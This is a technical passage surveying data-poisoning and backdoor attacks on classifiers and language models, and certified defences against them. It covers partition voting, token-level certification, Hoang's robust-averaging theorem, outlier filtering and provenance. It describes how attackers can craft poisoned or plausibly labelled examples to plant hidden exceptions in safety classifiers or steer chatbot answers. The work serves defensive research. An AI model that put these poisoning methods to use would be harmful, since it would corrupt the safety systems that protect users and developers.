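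The developer does not need clean data to use the guarantee. If the margin on a message exceeds 2K, removing any K examples from the training set would not have changed the verdict, even if the message contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such voting protects against backdoors if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. The developer has to check the margin on each message as it arrives, because a large margin on ordinary messages does not guarantee a large margin on messages with the trigger.

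The calculation assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model, which is usually too pessimistic. If controlling each model took eight, as it did for the earlier toy classifier, overturning a unanimous vote of 65 models would take 264 examples, eight in each of 33 parts.

### What counts as one injected example

If the hash function uses the contributor's name instead of the example, everything from one person goes into the same part. K is then a number of people, and someone who supplies 5,000 labels still controls only one vote. Fake accounts remain a problem, because 33 accounts in different parts could overturn the unanimous vote of 65.

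Synthetic data needs similar care when it is divided among models. The attack by Huang and colleagues turned 18 source examples into about 60. The variants could reach 60 models if they landed in different parts of the training data, but at most 18 if the developer kept all variants of a source together.

The parts of the training data must also be kept separate from the first step of the pipeline onward. If the labels come from an existing classifier, as they did for Cunningham and colleagues' probes, poison in that classifier could put wrong labels in every part.

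### The accuracy of small parts

Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes, but each model then learns from less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column shows how many injections or deletions the models can withstand while their vote still classifies at least half of the test images correctly.

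| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |

Fifty images per part were enough for the easy digits, but adding parts on the photographs lowered both accuracy and protection. Weak models disagree, which shrinks the vote margins.

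A variant that defends only against flipped labels did much better. Its models all shared features learned from the whole set of images without their labels, and each was trained on the labels from only one part. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the vote was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 flipped labels. The result is encouraging for safety classifiers, which developers usually build on a pretrained language model. But the guarantee then covers only the later training data, and poison in the shared pretraining data could affect every vote.

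Voting can make rare harms harder to detect. Suppose 33 of the 33,000 examples concern one unusual kind of harm. If they are spread at random over 65 parts, only about 26 models train on any of them. If the other 39 do not recognise the harm, the majority will classify it as harmless, although a single model trained on all 33 examples might have caught it. With only ten such examples, at least 55 models train on none. If those 55 vote "harmless", the margin is at least 45, and the guarantee means that 22 injected examples cannot change the wrong verdict.

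*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a pattern that gives stronger guarantees. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests there is limited room for improvement. According to the conjecture, if learning a verdict takes at least n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of size N. If that is right, both partition voting and finite aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as it can.

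### Guarantees for language models

A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, and each depends on those before it, so a guarantee for one verdict does not directly extend to the whole answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token in turn.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between preventing any change and preventing a particular harmful one. Suppose 10 of 20 models begin a refusal with "Sorry" and the other 10 with "I". Switching one vote can change the first word, but the answer is still a refusal. An attacker who wants it to begin with "Sure" has to switch eight votes to win outright. Their algorithm calculates this larger number.

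The largest test used 500 models of about a billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a different 100 of 50,000 examples of software-tool use. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to the data, or 0.5% of it, to make the vote choose a different valid tool call, and the theoretical maximum was 250. The models probably agreed so often because they all started from the same pretrained model. Without fine-tuning, that model chose the right tool 40% of the time. The vote chose it 67% of the time, so many of the protected choices may have been wrong.

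Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 changes. A vote among linear probes should take far less compute, since the probes can all use the same activations.

Ghitu and Wicker also divided Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues into 20 parts and trained a model on each with DPO. With 20 votes, the guarantee can cover at most nine changes, however many pairs each part contains. The next table gives the share of prompts whose first token is guaranteed, as a range across three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

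| Guarantee | One change | Five changes | Nine changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first token stays the same | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| The first token is not that of a given harmful answer | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |

For nine changes, the text guaranteed to stay the same averaged at most half a token. A second calculation, which bounds how many prompts in a batch one attack can affect, raised the lower right-hand figure to 93–99%. But it gives little assurance about any single prompt an attacker cares about.

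Voting also helped against an attack far larger than the guarantee covers. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In the most successful case, the attack worked 49% of the time on a single model trained on all the data, but only 6% of the time on the vote. Voting made the attack less effective for every model and subject tested. Poisoned pairs must have reached every part of the training data, so none of the voting models trained on clean data. One likely reason voting still helped is that the models seldom mentioned the subject at the same point in an answer, so it lacked a majority. Each model also trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

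## What robust averaging cannot do

The defences described so far work when clean examples outweigh the corrupted ones, or when the corrupted ones stand out. Both conditions can fail. In a model with many parameters, a few carefully written examples may have more influence than a large clean majority. Corrupted examples that resemble a rare but genuine kind of data also do not stand out.

### Hoang's theorem

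Hoang considers a developer who trains a linear or logistic regression by gradient descent, but replaces the mean of the examples' gradients with a robust average. This is either the geometric median or the clipped mean, the average of the gradients after clipping. There are H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D parameters. If

D ≥ 169 H²/P²

then for any target weights α, the attacker can almost always find P examples that make the robust average exactly zero at α. Training that arrives at α then stays there. With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters.

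Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so each honest example's gradient points mostly in its own direction and carries little information about where the weights should go. An attacker can choose an example's content so that its whole gradient pushes the weights in the direction the attacker wants. Each poisoned example therefore has about as much influence as √D honest ones, where D is the number of dimensions.

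The proof for the geometric median has four steps.

1. The geometric median ignores distance, so at α each honest example pulls with a strength of 1 in the direction of its gradient. The attacker writes examples whose gradient at α is zero. Each can absorb a pull of up to 1 from any direction, much as a group of tied scores holds an ordinary median in place. The robust average is therefore zero if the honest pulls add up to a vector no longer than P.
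2. The average honest pull has a length of at most 12/√D, because the individual pulls hardly agree.
3. With a probability of at least 1 − 2/D, chance adds at most 56√(2H ln D) to the honest total.
4. If H is at least 6272 D ln D, that chance term is no larger than H/√D. The honest total is then at most 13H/√D, which is no more than P when D reaches the threshold (169 is 13²).

The same steps apply to the clipped mean, with the clipping limit as the maximum pull. In linear regression, an attacker can easily carry out the attack by drawing features from the same distribution as the honest ones and labelling each example with the target model's prediction. A defender who inspects only the features will find nothing unusual.

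### The constants and the scaling

The condition on H in the last step requires about 1.5 × 10¹¹ honest examples at 1.7 million parameters, and about 45 million at 1,024 parameters, the fewest the theorem covers. For a safety classifier with 4,096 weights and 10,000 honest examples, the proof's bounds guarantee that the attack succeeds only with about 25,000 poisoned examples, which would already be a majority of the data. The theorem therefore proves nothing useful about fine-tuning sets of ordinary size.

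The constants are loose, however. For linear regression with normally distributed features, the length of the honest total can be calculated directly. It is about

√(H + 0.64 H²/D)

and the attacker needs that many poisoned examples. With 10,000 honest examples, the numbers are:

| Parameters | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 800 |
| 4,096 | about 160 |
| 1,000,000 | about 100 |

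With 4,096 parameters, each honest example contributes only 0.0125 in the direction that all the honest examples share, and these contributions add up to 125. Their random parts add up to about 100 at right angles to the shared direction, which brings the combined total to 160. Adding parameters shrinks the shared part but not the random part, so the combined total never falls below √H. For real training sets, this scaling is a better reason for concern than the theorem's threshold.

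### Objections to the dimension argument

The theorem assumes that honest features are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, but the activations of language models are not. If most of their variation lies in 100 directions, honest gradients are about as aligned with one another as they would be in 100 dimensions, and the attacker needs closer to 800 examples than 160. Estimating the danger from the raw number of parameters therefore overstates it.

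The attacker must also control the content of the examples. Hoang estimates that label flips are √D times less harmful in high dimensions, because someone who only flips labels has to use the existing features. A dishonest annotator therefore lacks the control the theorem assumes, and someone who writes poisoned text has only part of it, because the text affects the activations indirectly. Limiting the length of the feature vectors would not help much, because the attack depends on their direction.

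Training can stop at a stationary point, but Hoang does not prove that it will get there. The poisoned examples in the linear recipe have zero gradient only at α. A short distance away, their gradients point in almost random directions, like those of the far more numerous honest examples, so the weights would probably drift past α. An attacker who knows the starting weights could do better by adding P copies of one example whose features point from the start towards α. If P is comfortably larger than the number of honest examples, the geometric median equals the gradient that the copies share, and every step leads towards α. Removing duplicates would stop the crudest version of this attack.

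The result for the geometric median is weaker than it sounds for logistic regression, which is closer to safety probes and reward models. The gradient is (σ(αᵀx) − y)x, and its direction depends on the features and the label but not on the weights α. Whether the geometric median of the gradients is zero depends only on their directions, so it is zero at every α or at none. The poisoned examples in the proof have all their features set to zero, and they would freeze a probe at its starting weights instead of moving it to a chosen target, which any accuracy test would reveal. For the clipped mean, the proof needs poisoned examples with particular gradients, and the limit Lu and colleagues found for logistic regression means that such examples do not always exist.

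Hoang suggests that beyond the threshold a defence might be hopeless with any reasonable average, but leaves the question open. This seems doubtful for spectral filters. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, their gradients would all have to point opposite the honest mean gradient and be 100 times as long to cancel it in a filtered average. In linear regression with normal features, this would raise the variance in that direction about fiftyfold, which is the kind of change a filter detects. A filter needs on the order of D/ε² examples, or 1.7 × 10¹⁰ here, and the theorem assumes more than that. So a filtered average should defeat the attack in the setting where Hoang's result is proved.

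Fine-tuning sets are much too small for such a filter. With 4,096 parameters and 1% poison, it would need about 41 million examples. According to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), the gradients of modern networks have more than 2³⁰ (about a billion) dimensions.

For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument. The gradient for one input can take as many values as there are labels, which suggests a threshold higher by that factor. Real gradients are not isotropic, and an attacker may be unable to produce the gradients the attack requires, so Hoang expects takeovers to need still larger models. A penalty on large weights also limits the attacker. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖α‖² and a clipping limit Δ, the clipped mean cannot balance the penalty's gradient when ‖α‖ exceeds Δ/λ.

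### Training with fewer dimensions

If high dimension favours the attacker, a developer can train on fewer features. Hoang tested this on synthetic data with 5,000 honest examples and up to 5,000 features for linear regression or 1,000 for logistic regression. The true weight of the kth feature was 1/√k, and the models used only the first d features. As d rose, the error under attack first fell, because the model had more information, then rose above that of an untrained model. With a trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression. The best d shrank as the number of poisoned gradients grew.

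Hoang found the same U-shaped curve on two image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. These experiments used random features of the images, models with up to about 30,000 parameters, and one or two poisoned gradients in each batch of 1,000.

These experiments extend the theorem more than they test it, because they used the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover and for which arbitrary manipulation is not always possible. In the synthetic tests, the attacker also submitted a new gradient at every step, pointing away from the correct weights and multiplied by 1,000. Someone who poisons a dataset in advance cannot do that, since in linear regression a fixed example's gradient is always a multiple of its feature vector. Hoang also knew which features mattered least, which a developer would have to find out.

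For a safety probe, the developer could project 4,096 activations onto 100 directions before training. By the calculation above, that would raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs from about 160 to 800. The projection would also discard information, perhaps including the directions that reveal a rare kind of harm. The developer should choose the directions using trusted text, because an attacker could influence a choice based on the poisoned data.

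### Two worlds with the same dataset

Low dimension does not help if the corrupted examples look genuine. Suppose 60 of a safety classifier's 10,000 training examples are questions about doses of a restricted sedative, phrased as a vet would phrase them and labelled harmless. The labels are right if vets wrote the questions, but should be "harmful" if an attacker wrote them to open a loophole. The dataset is identical in both cases, so a training rule that takes only the dataset as input produces the same classifier, which is wrong about such questions in one of them.

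The same reasoning explains the minimum error that Bareilles and colleagues give for every robust average. Suppose 95 of 100 points lie at 0 and five lie at 1. If the five points at 1 are corrupted, all the honest points agree on 0, and a rule that tolerates five corrupted points must return 0. If instead those five are honest and five of the points at 0 are corrupted, the honest mean is 5/95, or 0.053. The data are the same, so the rule still returns 0, ignoring five honest points. Its squared error is 0.056 times the honest points' mean squared distance from their mean, which equals the minimum.

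The argument has three premises: the rule uses only the data, both worlds are possible, and the developer has no prior reason to favour one of them. A person who reads the 60 questions can often tell whether the labels are right, but doing so requires knowledge from outside the dataset, so the first premise no longer holds.

The two mistakes may not be equally harmful, however. Refusing to answer some vets is usually better than helping a poisoner, so a developer could keep rare examples labelled harmful and review rare ones labelled harmless. This policy is sensible, but it does not distinguish genuine rare examples from planted ones. An attacker who wants the classifier to block a harmless subject could exploit it by adding rare examples labelled harmful.

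### Backdoors as ordinary features

A backdoor can be planted with plausible, correctly labelled data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* gave an example in 2023, using an image classifier. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet dataset and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". Some triggers work without any attack on the training data. A small picture of a tennis ball, added to another image, can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", because the model learned that association from clean data.

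The researchers conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without assuming something about the data or the attack. Defences that look for outliers among a network's internal representations assume that poisoned examples form a separate group there, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that do not. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or simple, but a trigger such as a hat is neither. Some assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones, but correctly labelled poisoned examples can. Partition voting assumes that the features a model needs occur in many examples, but many useful features are rare.

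This defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. It measures a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains the feature changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. The experiments estimated this from models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, then removed the examples that seemed to share the strongest feature. In eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger had fallen as low as 11%, and the defence restored it to between 83% and 85% each time. Accuracy on clean images dropped by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

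The assumption at first failed for one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Half the dataset contained so many images with the trigger that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets fixed this, but the researchers could notice the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned.

A feature's strength is also a poor sign that an attacker planted it. The paper's example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, for which accuracy improves quickly with each extra picture. A rare kind of harm in a safety dataset could look the same. If there has been no attack, the strongest feature is genuine, and a developer who automatically removed its examples would delete some of the most informative data.

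### What outlier removal costs

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, gave strong evidence that developers cannot rely on deleting anomalies to clean a dataset. They tested five filters that remove points for being far from their class centre, far from their neighbours, badly fitted by the model or unusual in similar ways. Earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade these filters, failed against all five. The paper's new attacks were designed to evade them, and by adding 3% poisoned data they raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

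Some attacks placed many poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. Others searched for the most harmful points that would still pass the filters. The poisoned points did not need to have a high loss after training. Stronger regularization, which limits how much any one point can change the model, sometimes made the attack more effective. The model could no longer fit the few poisoned points, so they kept distorting it. The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the training method and the test set, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider could expect to achieve.

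Later defences dealt with some of these attacks. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the earlier failures to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. It proposes EPIc, which repeatedly drops examples during training if their gradients are isolated from the others. EPIc stops many attacks, but Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues found in *Like Oil and Water* (2025) that it also removes genuine minority examples.

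In one experiment, a model had to classify photographs of faces as blond or not blond, and blond men were the smallest group. EPIc reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0.1%, but it also removed most of the images of blond men, at about the same rate as the poisoned images. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 41%, compared with 55% when the researchers stopped EPIc from removing images of blond men. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases.

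Methods that try to protect minorities have the opposite problem, because they can amplify the poison. One trains a model, finds the examples the model misclassifies and gives them more weight in a second round of training. On the same photographs, it selected 97% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 98% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images out of the selected group. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem, because any setting that kept the minority examples also kept enough poison to be amplified.

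Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues add an impossibility theorem that is narrower than the two-worlds argument. It concerns poison made by reversing the labels of the group that the model recognises best. Under its assumptions, these examples usually have a higher loss than those of any genuine group, so a method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples will amplify the poison. But a method that deletes the highest-loss examples first would remove the poison before the minority, so the loss is still informative in this case. For 90% certainty, the theorem also requires the standard deviation of the model's probabilities within each group to be less than 12% of the gap between the groups' averages.

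Losing rare examples from safety data can matter more than losing a few points of accuracy on an image classifier. A new kind of jailbreak may appear in only a handful of training examples, and those may be the only ones from which the classifier can learn to block it. Deleting them leaves a gap in the classifier's coverage even if no attacker has poisoned the data.

### Trusted data, provenance and access

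Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that any effective trigger attack is detectable. Their test uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for an input, once based on the suspect data and once based on data known to be clean. If each list omits the true label for at most 5% of ordinary inputs, the two lists share a label for at least 90% of them. When an input contains the trigger, an effective attack leaves only the attacker's label on the first list, and the second list excludes that label, so the lists do not overlap. Against Witches' Brew, which makes tiny changes to training images so that the model misclassifies a particular target, the test missed 9% of poisoned items and gave false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

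This does not refute the argument of *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, because the clean dataset supplies information that the poisoned one lacks. Part of the guarantee also follows from the definition, since an attack counts as effective only if it changes the plausible labels in this way. In control engineering, *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves that nobody can identify the altered measurements with certainty from poisoned data alone, even if they know the maximum number of corrupted channels. Identification can be possible under an additional assumption, such as that a long enough stretch of the data is free from attack.

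Trusted data also helps with high dimension. Testing a model on 400 verified examples estimates its accuracy to within about five percentage points, however many parameters it has. Such a test would expose most takeovers of the kind Hoang describes, but it would miss a narrow exception unless it included inputs that the exception covers. If one message in 2,000 concerns the sedative, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none.

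Developers therefore need to choose trusted examples by category. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that defences based on a clean reference set typically use 10 to 1,000 examples sampled in the same way as the rest of the data, so the set is unlikely to include enough examples of any minority. They expect a balanced set to help, but warn that it is hard to collect enough rare examples and to be sure that none are poisoned. Once a developer suspects a category, however, checking a few examples can be enough. An expert who verified ten of the 60 sedative questions would probably find out whether they were poisoned.

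Provenance, the record of where each example came from, can also separate the two worlds. Sixty questions from 40 established veterinary practices are much less suspicious than 60 from one new account. Hoang proposes averaging each source's gradients first and then taking a robust average across sources. Suppose 100 honest people each supply 100 examples for the linear model with 4,096 parameters. If the developer treats every example separately, an attacker needs 160 poisoned examples, which could come from two accounts. Grouping examples by source raises the number of dishonest accounts needed to about 19, by a similar calculation. Hoang conjectures, but has not proved, that grouping raises the dimension threshold in proportion to the number of examples per source. Hoang also notes that the attack is easier when honest people disagree with one another.

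Provenance records can be false or incomplete. Esfandiari and colleagues observe that standard security practice does not stop an insider, or an attacker who steals a trusted name and edits an existing dataset. They also describe an attack on Wikipedia in which someone adds errors to pages just before a scheduled snapshot, so the errors enter the training data before volunteers can correct them. A signature on a model shows who released it, but not whether it was trained on another model's poisoned output.

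Access limits help even when the records are unreliable, because they restrict how much anyone can change. Most robust methods require the developer to supply an upper limit on the share or number (K) of corrupted examples, and the developer cannot check that limit from the data alone. If no employee can edit more than 50 examples without a second person's approval, the developer can justify setting K at 50 for a single insider, although 50 examples may still be enough to plant a hidden exception.
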